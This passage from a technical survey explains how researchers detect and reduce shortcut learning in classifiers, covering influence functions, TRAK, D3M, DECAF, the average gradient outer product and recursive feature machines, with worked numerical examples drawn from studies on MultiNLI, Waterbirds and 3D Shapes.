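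Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis. A model that treats shared words as a sign that the hypothesis follows would get the first pair right and the second wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

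McCoy and colleagues also built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The hypothesis follows in half of them, so a model that always answered "follows" would score 50%. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right when the hypothesis followed, but when it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. One of the four, the widely used language model BERT, was wrong on every pair where the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured an average accuracy on HANS of about 52% for BERT and 74% for its successor RoBERTa.

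HANS shows how the models behave, but not which training pairs taught them to do so. Influence functions address that question.

### How influence functions work

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from robust statistics to neural networks. The technique estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. Measuring the change directly requires retraining the model without that example, so measuring it for 10,000 examples takes 10,000 training runs.

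Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with weights θ, and let training choose the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. The estimate takes four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is zero.
2. Giving example z a little extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to this gradient, so the weights must move by some amount Δ to bring it back to zero.
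3. A small move changes the gradient by HΔ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input z′ then changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that z supported the prediction. These gradients are with respect to the weights, whereas the AGOP uses gradients with respect to the input.

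A model with a single parameter θ, fitted to the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 with the loss ½(θ − y)², shows how good the approximation is. The best θ is the mean, 1, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 4 changes θ by (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75, while the true change is −1. With 10,000 values, the predicted and true changes would differ by 0.01%.

Neural network training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and H may have zero or negative eigenvalues, in which case the derivation fails. The usual repair, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such repairs move the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out.

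The Hessian H is also too large to store. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers, which have about 28 million weights, but even that Hessian has about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries. But software can multiply H by a vector without forming H, which is enough to compute v = H⁻¹g for a gradient g. The computation starts with v = g and repeatedly replaces v with g + v − Hv. The result stops changing when Hv = g. With a single weight, H = 0.5 and g = 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, ..., approaching 2. Han and colleagues used 2,500 repetitions, and scoring 10,000 training examples for one test input took about 10 minutes on one graphics card.

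### Compressing the gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduce the cost by approximating the network near its trained weights as a linear function of those weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression in which each example's input is its own gradient. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions of numbers to k numbers, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. If φᵢ is the compressed gradient of training example i and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to its correct label, the score is

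φ(z′)ᵀ (Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian and is only k × k, or 17 million entries for k = 4,096. Dividing it by n gives an average gradient outer product, with gradients taken with respect to weights instead of inputs. TRAK averages the result over several models trained on random subsets of the data and then sets small scores to zero.

To test such scores, Park and colleagues train new models on random subsets of the training data. They predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. On average, TRAK needed over 100 times less computation to do about as well as datamodels, which fit the scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models.

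### Shared words in the influential pairs

Han and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, and it reached 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI's development set. They then ranked the training pairs by their influence on the model's predictions for 30 HANS pairs. To test the rankings, they retrained the model without the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction. This lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

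One HANS pair describes a secretary encouraging a manager, with the premise in the passive voice and the hypothesis in the active. The most supportive training pairs included "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", and a sentence paired with itself. In all of the top pairs the two sentences shared words, though none of the pairs was about managers or encouragement.

To measure this, the researchers plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence in standard deviations, and fitted a parabola. A positive quadratic coefficient means overlap is higher among pairs that strongly support or oppose the prediction. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, the quadratic term at ten standard deviations adds 0.33 to the fitted overlap for HANS pairs and 0.065 for ordinary pairs.

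The researchers already suspected word overlap, because McCoy and colleagues had described it and built HANS to test for it. So the result doesn't show that someone without this suspicion would have noticed the pattern.

The coefficient also may not measure reliance. Influence may favour training pairs that resemble the test pair, and every HANS pair has full overlap. The average coefficient was 0.00328 when the model answered "follows" and 0.00330 when it didn't. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the overlap in the second case, but then the coefficient can't distinguish predictions that followed the shortcut from those that didn't.

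In another test, they negated the hypotheses, changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as competition between two shortcuts. But negating the hypothesis also lowers the test pair's own overlap from 100% to 57%, so the overlap coefficient could have fallen simply because influential training examples resemble the test pair. Repeating the analysis on a model trained on data without the correlation would help settle this. The researchers call the presence of a feature in the influential examples a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to have exploited it.

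### Why input gradients are awkward for words

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a small amount. BERT first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and the gradients are taken with respect to these numbers. A small step in embedding space usually produces a vector that no text could produce. Replacing a word with embedding e by another with embedding e′ changes the output by roughly ∇f · (e′ − e), but this estimate may be poor because the step is large. Han and colleagues score each word by multiplying its gradient by its embedding, which estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, though the zero vector isn't the embedding of any word either.

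Position is also a problem, because the fifth word has a different role in each sentence. Summing the gradient outer products over positions, as Beaglehole and colleagues do with image patches, gives a 768 × 768 matrix. Its top eigenvectors might reveal reliance on words like "not" and "never" if the embeddings of those words point in similar directions. Word overlap is harder to detect because it is a relation between words.

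Suppose a model compares one premise word with one hypothesis word by computing f = θaᵀb, where a and b are their embeddings and θ = 1. The gradients with respect to a and b are b and a, respectively. If every embedding coordinate is +1 or −1, every diagonal entry of the AGOP equals 1, whether or not the words ever match. An auditor could tell from the diagonal that the model uses both words, but not that it compares them. If the coordinates are also random and independent, the comparison shows up only in the entries that link a coordinate of a with the same coordinate of b, and adding up over positions discards those entries.

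The derivative with respect to the weight θ is aᵀb, which is 768 when the words match and typically about 28 in magnitude when they don't. If we ignore a factor for how well the model fits each example, training pairs with matching words therefore rank far above the rest in influence when the test pair's words also match.

Han and colleagues found a difference of this kind in real models. When BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative, training examples that contained the test input's most salient word tended to be more influential, but this was not the case in language inference.

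### A list of examples or a direction

The AGOP gives an auditor directions in input space to interpret, whereas influence functions give a ranked list of training examples, and the auditor has to find what they have in common. Sentences are easier to interpret than eigenvectors, but ten sentence pairs can share many properties by chance, so it helps to compare them with a random sample. A similar difficulty arose in the radiograph study, where ranked training images helped mainly when the test image contained the tag.

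One AGOP summarises thousands of inputs, while an influence ranking normally concerns a single prediction. An auditor can, however, average influence scores over many predictions. Influence functions also require the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Methods that rank training examples by influence can show where a shortcut came from. If the two sentences nearly copy each other in many of the influential pairs, a developer can remove some of those pairs or collect more counterexamples. The AGOP can't identify these pairs because it depends only on the function the model computes and the inputs in the average, not on which data produced that function.

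*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* combines the two kinds of explanation by marking the important pixels in influential training images. In its sheep experiment, as more of the training images contained the patch, the network became less accurate on sheep and the method gave the patch more weight.

### Removing the harmful examples

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK to improve worst-group accuracy. They average the scores over the validation examples in each group, then combine the groups into one score per training example:

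Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ_g,ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

Here τ_g,ᵢ is the average score of training example i for group g, and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group. Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 0.1, which gives them weights of 87% and 13%. A training example that scores −1 for the first group and +3 for the second has a total score of −0.48. The method removes every example with a negative total and retrains the model.

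The MultiNLI shortcut in this study was negation words, which appear more often in pairs that contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Original | Groups cut to equal size | D3M | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
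| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

On the age task, equalizing group sizes required removing 30,000 examples, while D3M removed about 10,000. The subgroups with the most negative average scores included young people with grey hair, some of whom had platinum blond hair mislabeled as grey. Removing the five worst subgroups entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, which was lower than the accuracy D3M achieved by removing examples more selectively.

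The version without group labels finds groups from the main direction in which the score vectors vary. For MultiNLI, however, the researchers looked for a direction that separated examples with negation from those without, so they already knew what to look for, as Han and colleagues did.

Their scores came from 100 models, each trained on half of the data, which took roughly as much computation as 50 full training runs. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) needs only two forward passes per training example. It perturbs each input in a fixed way and checks whether the prediction flips, which happens far more often for examples that go against the shortcut. Using these flips to rebalance the Waterbirds training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 81.0% that D3M reached without group labels, so influence scores may not justify their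 extra computation when the goal is to repair a model.

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on the small language model GPT-2, using 400 retrained models to check the predictions:

| Method | Approach | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates the run in a few segments | 0.39 |
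| EK-FAC | Influence function with a factorised Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report a similar gap for an image classifier. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, their method, MAGIC, achieved a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC has to replay the training run, so an auditor who has only the finished model cannot use it. It also needs a separate pass back through training for each query, but the average loss on a set of counterexamples such as HANS could serve as a single query.

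The methods that need less compute can be made more accurate if they are given more time. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that keeping more of each gradient improved the correlation but took longer.

None of these comparisons involved a known shortcut, and shortcuts may be a hard case because a model can learn the same rule from many training examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts and checked whether each method could find the documents that stated them. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions reduced that share to almost zero, so shared wording can mislead attribution too.

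Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, which gives less weight to examples on which a shortcut makes the model confident, as happens with an AGOP computed from probabilities. They removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and some misleading ones, this raised the share recovered by one simple method from 0.01 to 1.00. On a separate benchmark, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's factual accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the changed loss. The main set of experiments took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

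Sindlinger and colleagues tested directly whether influential training examples contain the grammatical pattern that they should. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain pattern, then looked at the ten most influential sentences for test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Up to 86% of the influential sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For reflexives, a simple word-matching search found the pattern every time. Many of the influential sentences without the pattern were still related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Someone who didn't already know the pattern could easily infer the wrong one from these sentences.

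*Concept Influence* (2026) similarly criticizes standard influence for depending too much on the syntax of the test input. It replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a concept's activation inside the model, but someone must again name the concept.

Ravuru and Srivastava detect shortcuts without using attribution. They use a language model to propose surface patterns, written as short programs, from unlabelled training pairs. They keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label, then use a second language model to edit them out of real inputs and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was strongly associated with its label (odds ratio 10), but neither model relied on it.

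No person named the two shortcuts in advance, but researchers have written about them since 2018, so the language model that proposed them was probably trained on text that describes them. A fairer test would use a planted shortcut that nobody has written about.

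## Wall colour and object shape: measuring reliance by changing one factor

Editing a suspected pattern out of a sentence or photograph usually changes other features too. Computer-generated scenes avoid this problem. The 3D Shapes dataset contains 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, one for every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and orientation. For every picture, there is therefore another that differs only in wall colour.

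Lei You's *DECAF* (2026), short for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility", uses such twins to study how classifiers respond when one factor changes.

### Pairs and their gradual reveal

The method takes two pictures that differ in one factor and a model that gives each picture a score, such as the probability of a class. The final effect, d, is the difference between the model's scores on the two complete pictures. The size of d directly measures how much the model relies on that factor for that pair.

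DECAF also records how the difference develops as the model sees more of the pictures. Both start as the same random noise, which gives way to the real pictures in stages. Since the noise is identical for the two, any difference r(t) between the scores at stage t comes from the factor. The method then sorts these differences:

- If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, differences with the same sign as d count as evidence and differences with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
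- If d is below the threshold, all the differences count as fragility. The model then reacts to the factor in partly revealed pictures but hardly at all in complete ones.

The averages of the three parts add up to the average size of r(t), the total magnitude. Here are three invented pairs with a threshold of 0.02 and three equally weighted stages:

| Differences at the three stages | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility | Total |
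|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.3, 0.69, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The total is the same for all three pairs, but changing the factor in the complete picture moves the score by 0.6 in the first pair and by 0.01 in the last. The final effect alone would also have distinguished these pairs, so it isn't obvious that an auditor needs the earlier stages.

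### Reversing the correlation

To check the method against known behaviour, Lei You trained networks to recognise an object's shape in pictures where the wall colour was correlated with the label at a strength of 0.95 or 0.99. The study used 52 checkpoints saved during eight training runs across two architectures.

Reliance on wall colour was measured as the accuracy a checkpoint lost when the correlation between colour and label reversed. If wall colour agrees with the label in 95% of one test set and 5% of another, a network that uses only the wall scores 95% and 5%, a loss of 90 percentage points, while one that uses only the shape loses nothing. This measure doesn't use gradients or saliency maps, so it can serve as ground truth for any detector.

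The evidence margin, which is the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape, had a correlation of 0.936 with the accuracy lost (90% interval 0.885 to 0.961). Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the interval comes from resampling whole runs. In six runs, the network's reliance on wall colour changed during training, and the margin was positively associated with it in each. The other two runs used small vision transformers trained at the stronger correlation. These never stopped relying on wall colour, and their margin stayed high.

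The study doesn't report the same correlation for the final effect alone. This simpler measure might have worked just as well, because the score of a network that relies on wall colour should change when the wall colour in a complete picture changes.

### Backgrounds in photographs

ImageNet-9 offers a similar test on photographs. It sorts images into nine broad classes and provides versions with the same object but a background from another photograph. Lei You used it to audit 72 classifiers. Of these, 24 were existing ImageNet models and 48 were trained for the study with different kinds of background.

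The headline comparison used 32 of these models and 768 objects. It asked which of three behaviours each case showed:

- Evidence: a background from a random class changes the prediction or lowers the probability of the true class by at least 0.20.
- Contradiction: the model switches to the class that goes with the new background.
- Fragility: the final effect is below 0.02, but blurring, noise or another corruption of the background still changes the prediction or shifts the probability by at least 0.20.

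In 96.4% of 8,289 comparisons between cases with nearly equal total magnitude, the largest DECAF component matched a behaviour that was present, compared with 35.0% for magnitude alone.

We can infer little from this gap about how well magnitude detects reliance. Magnitude is a single number, which can't distinguish three labels, so a score near one third was inevitable. The labels and the components also share a cut-off, because only pairs with a final effect below 0.02 can show fragility, and DECAF assigns exactly those pairs to fragility. Part of the 96.4% therefore follows from the definitions.

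Total magnitude separated models that rely on the background from those that don't almost as well as evidence did, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.930. The final effect alone reached 0.960, but it had an advantage because the label itself describes a change between complete pictures.

The earlier stages help more when the test changes the image in a different way from the explanation. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with replaceable parts, the study ranked the parts by importance and compared the rankings with the effects of two other kinds of replacement. The average rank correlation was 0.406 for nine-stage DECAF and 0.324 for the final effect. On ImageNet, when the test used the same deletion as the explanation, they scored 0.379 and 0.371.

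### Model calls

The study lists how many passes through the model each method needed per image on ImageNet-9:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1 | 1 |
| BlurIG (gradients along a path from a blurred image) | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 16 | 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 16 | 16 |
| DECAF, nine stages | 18 | 0 |
| Occlusion (covers one square at a time) | 49 | 0 |
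| RISE (random masks) | 256 | 0 |

The AGOP of a single output needs two passes per image, the same as the first row. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* says that computing all the derivatives together takes at most four to six times as much computation as one evaluation, however many inputs there are. DECAF's 18 passes cover only one factor. For all six factors of 3D Shapes, with one changed version per factor, nine stages would take 9 × 7 = 63 passes. Skipping the reveal and measuring only the final effects would take seven passes.

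DECAF and plain swaps require only the model's scores, so an auditor can use them on a model accessed through a remote interface.

### What squaring and averaging discard

Lei You did not test the AGOP, but the objection to magnitude applies to it. For a direction v, the AGOP gives the mean squared slope of the output along v, which also measures only the size of a response.

Suppose a network's output depends on the object's colour, and the slope for colour depends on whether the wall is light or dark. Half of the pictures have each kind of wall:

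| Effect of object colour | Slope, light wall | Slope, dark wall | Mean squared slope | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Reverses | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Disappears on dark walls | 2.83 | 0 | 4 | 1.41 |

The AGOP diagonal has the same entry for object colour in all three cases, although the networks would behave very differently in a room with dark walls. Lei You trained 30 networks on tasks of these three kinds. Contradiction correlated at 0.961 with how often changing the wall colour swapped the predicted label, while total magnitude correlated at −0.036.

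An auditor can recover much of this from gradients. Separate AGOPs for light and dark walls reveal the effect that disappears, and the mean gradient for each group reveals the one that reverses. But the auditor has to think of splitting the pictures by wall colour. Evidence and contradiction have limits too. Swapping the two pictures in a pair changes neither measure, so they don't show which class a red wall favours.

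It is harder to tell from gradients whether an effect survives a full-sized change, because tiny, rapid ripples have steep slopes that cancel over any realistic distance. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* rules this out when the slope for an input is at least c in size everywhere. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, that input then accounts for a variance of at least c²/12 in the output. This bound depends on the minimum slope, not the average. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) weights the squared slopes differently across an input's range, but still gives only an upper bound on the input's effect.

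The Morris method, used in engineering, is a compromise between a gradient and a full swap. It moves one input by a sizeable step, divides the change in the output by the step, and averages the results over random starting points. It is much less sensitive than a gradient to small ripples in the model's output, but it needs a separate evaluation for every input, which is impractical when the inputs are the pixels of a photograph.

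### Factors that nobody has named

An intervention requires someone to name the factor and to find or make inputs that differ only in that factor. The AGOP requires neither, so an auditor can compute its diagonal without suspecting a particular feature beforehand, as when it highlighted the eyes in the lipstick classifier.

This use has some theory behind it. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) concerns targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. It gives conditions under which the AGOP of a fitted kernel regression, a predictor based on similarity to the training examples, recovers those directions without a list of candidates. However, those directions determine the target, whereas a shortcut may only be correlated with it.

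Other methods can suggest candidates too. The detector in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. It clearly identified three of the four planted shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, but for the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had learned no shortcut.

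When no twin images exist, a generator can sometimes make them. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. The method moves an image's code against the gradient of a classifier's score until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise, then rebuilds the image. It then runs classifiers for other attributes on the original and altered images. If lowering the score for "smiling" also lowers the score for "arched eyebrows", the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

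The researchers measure this by dividing the second classifier's change by the first's. As a check, they added 0.3 times the eyebrow score to a smile classifier, which raised the ratio from 0.01 to 0.97 in their example image. For Waterbirds, the average ratio between a waterbird classifier and a water-background classifier was 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.25 after training that protects the worst group.

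This still requires a set of named attributes, though a set of 40 makes it easier to find something unexpected. The altered images can also mislead because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the autoencoder may be unable to change some features, and two classifiers' predictions can change together because both rely on the same shortcut. An auditor could also compute the AGOP over the autoencoder's codes. Its top directions would then correspond to changes in a plausible image, so the auditor could rebuild images along them and see what changes.

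### A fair test of the AGOP

The 52 checkpoints would make a good test for the AGOP, because their reliance on the wall varies and the reversal measures it independently. One could run it as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the difference between the two class logits, on new pictures where wall colour and shape are unrelated.
2. Find the pixels that change between each picture and its twin with a different wall, and add up the AGOP diagonal over the pixels that usually change. Do the same for shape.
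3. Divide both sums by the total of the diagonal, since logits tend to grow during training, and subtract the share for shape from the share for the wall.
4. Correlate this margin with the accuracy lost on reversal, and compare the result with the correlations for DECAF's evidence and for the final effect.

The wall covers more pixels than the object, so a network that doesn't rely on one more than the other could still have a positive margin. This wouldn't affect the correlation much, but it would matter to an auditor who has only one network. Runs without a shortcut would show what margin to expect by chance, and runs with floor colour as the shortcut would show whether the diagonal points to the right factor. To test whether the AGOP can suggest candidate shortcuts, someone who doesn't know which runs are which should try to name the shortcut from the diagonal.

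The wall colours are separate values, so the AGOP could miss a network's response to them, just as it could miss a step between two clusters. If the AGOP did well anyway, that would be good evidence that such steps are uncommon in trained networks.

No published study appears to have compared the AGOP with other detectors against this kind of ground truth. The closest comparison is in *Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They trained recursive feature machines to predict properties such as how well molecules dissolve in water, using inputs that recorded which chemical fragments each molecule contains. They ranked the inputs with a score that combines the AGOP with the molecules' own values, and compared the top ten with those from two standard methods, permutation importance and SHAP. Permutation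 importance measures the loss in performance when one input is shuffled across the data. SHAP averages an input's contribution over many subsets of the other inputs.

| Dataset and encoding | Shared with permutation importance | Shared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| ESOL, 167 inputs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ESOL, 2,048 inputs | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| ESOL, 311 inputs | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| FreeSolv, 167 inputs | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
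| FreeSolv, 2,048 inputs | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| FreeSolv, 311 inputs | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Two random sets of ten from 167 inputs would share 0.6 inputs on average, so even the weakest agreement is well above chance. Permutation importance is also a kind of intervention, so the agreement is some evidence that the ranking reflects reliance. But there was no planted shortcut, so nobody can tell which method is right where they disagree. Shen and colleagues also report that their ranking took much less time than the other two.

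Evidence about methods closely related to the AGOP is mixed. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) found that the plain gradient was among the methods least likely to highlight unimportant features, but that its maps differed little between models that should have had different explanations. In the FunnyBirds test, the gradient multiplied by the input had a rank correlation of only 0.019 with the effects of replacing parts. These methods produce maps of single images, so averaging squared gradients over many images could do better or worse.

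### Reducing sensitivity during training

If large slopes along a shortcut direction contribute to reliance on the shortcut, reducing those slopes should reduce the reliance. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, tested this with a training method called SITAR. An encoder turns each image into a list of coordinates, with a penalty that encourages each coordinate to represent a separate property. SITAR then computes vⱼ, the size of the correlation between coordinate j and the label. It adds random noise with standard deviation αvⱼ to that coordinate, where α sets the overall noise strength, and penalises the classifier if its logits change.

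For small noise, the change in the logits is the Jacobian times the noise, so the average penalty is approximately

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² Aⱼⱼ

where Aⱼⱼ is the AGOP diagonal for the encoder's coordinates. A coordinate with correlation 0.9 therefore carries nine times the penalty of one with correlation 0.3. The researchers call this targeted Jacobian regularisation. The classifier also has to predict the label from the noisy coordinates, which adds a similar penalty and a term for curvature.

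They first tried it on handwritten digits whose colour went with the label. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that used only the digit's shape would score about 75%. The table shows accuracy on test images with the colours reversed:

| Training images in which colour matches the label | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
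| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The method lowers accuracy by about four points when there is no shortcut and prevents accuracy from collapsing when there is a strong one. Adding equal noise to every coordinate didn't help, so it matters which coordinates get more noise. The encoder also has to separate colour from shape. Weakening the penalty that encourages this separation reduced accuracy on the reversed images to about 10%.

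For the photograph datasets, the researchers removed every training image that contradicted the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA rose from 27.5% to 58.9%, but on Waterbirds it rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%. They attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of isolating a background in a few coordinates. With features from a pretrained network and the usual training images, Waterbirds improved from 72.6% to 87.3%, close to the 86.7% of an older method that gives more weight to misclassified examples. On tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

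These results support a link between slopes and reliance, since accuracy under a changed correlation improved when training penalised the slopes. The method's weak point is how it chooses its targets, because a high correlation with the label doesn't make a feature spurious, and the feature that defines the class often has the highest correlation. The coloured digits avoid this problem by design, because the wrong labels limit the correlation between shape and label to about 0.5, while the correlation between colour and label is about 0.8 in the 90% condition. Pal and colleagues also chose between versions of their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels if that data includes the minority groups, even though training does not.

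This kind of training also makes the AGOP less useful as a check afterwards. The penalty lowers the diagonal entries, but a classifier could satisfy it by keeping its output nearly flat around each training example and changing it sharply in between. To find out whether such a classifier still relies on colour, an auditor would have to change the colour and compare the predictions.

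## Recursive feature machines on tables and on language model activations

Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked their results from the star and lipstick experiments with recursive feature machines (RFMs), which reweight their inputs by the average gradient outer product (AGOP) after each fit.

The usual version is based on kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. A kernel K(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − z‖/L), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Since the formula is fixed in advance, an irrelevant column adds as much to the distance as a relevant one. An RFM corrects this with a matrix M:

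1. Start with M equal to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Multiply every input by M and fit f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(Mx, Mxᵢ). The weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K holds the similarities between training examples, y holds the labels, and λ is a penalty on large weights.
3. Compute the AGOP A of f over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with Aᶜ and return to step 2.

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, give 1/4 and 1/2 as typical values of c and ten as a typical maximum number of rounds. They keep the predictor from whichever round does best on validation data.

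### How reweighting amplifies a leak

Suppose a lender wants to predict how much of each loan will go unpaid. The first column of its table is the borrower's earlier debt, and the second is the number of letters that debt collectors have sent. The second column is a leak, meaning it contains information about the outcome that won't be available when the lender makes a prediction. Collectors write after missed payments, so a new applicant has no letters.

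Let both columns have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the fit be linear with λ = 1. If the first round gives slopes of 1 for debt and 2 for letters, the AGOP diagonal is (1, 4). Using only the diagonal and c = 1/2, the algorithm multiplies the debt column by 1 and the letters column by 2. A slope of 2 on the letters now needs a weight of only 1, so the penalty restrains that column less than before. The slopes then develop as follows:

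| Round | Slope for debt | Slope for letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 4.20 |

Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, would give slopes of 1 and 4 on the same data. So the reweighting has almost removed a column that helps the prediction. With c = 1/4 the effect is milder, and the slopes settle at 0.33 and 3.33.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on which column is the cause. If the two column names were swapped, the algorithm would amplify the earlier debt and drop the letters. Choosing the best round on validation data doesn't help, because the validation loans have letters too.

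An RFM can also learn a pattern in the training set that no single column contains. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained RFMs to add two numbers modulo 61, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 61. They trained on all 3,721 pairs of numbers except the 61 pairs that add a number to itself, and the RFMs had 0% accuracy on those 61 pairs.

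Every training pair, such as 3 + 5, had its mirror image, 5 + 3, in the training set with the same answer. Features that link mirror images would fit the training data well but be useless for 3 + 3, which is its own mirror image. When the researchers moved one random pair out of the training set, test accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose to 98%. A quadratic kernel reached 91% after they moved 200 pairs. Accuracy stayed near zero when they moved pairs out together with their mirror images. Tomàs and colleagues also found that the learned matrices encode the symmetry. The AGOP showed what the RFM had learned, which was a property of how the experimenters had split the data.

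### Why tables suit the AGOP

A column in a table has a name and means the same thing in every row, whereas a pixel may show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next. An auditor can therefore see from a large diagonal entry which feature to question. The next steps are also easier than with images, because the auditor can replace the column's values with those from other rows or retrain without the column.

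Beaglehole and colleagues designed xRFM, a version of the RFM for tables, partly to account for each column having its own meaning. The usual Gaussian and Laplace kernels don't account for this, because they give the same similarities after any rotation of the inputs. xRFM also tries kernels that depend on the choice of columns, and using only the AGOP diagonal, which rescales columns without mixing them.

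xRFM splits large tables before fitting. It trains a quick RFM on a sample of rows, projects every row onto the top eigenvector of the AGOP, and cuts the data in half at the median. It repeats this until each part has at most about 60,000 rows, and then trains a separate RFM on each part.

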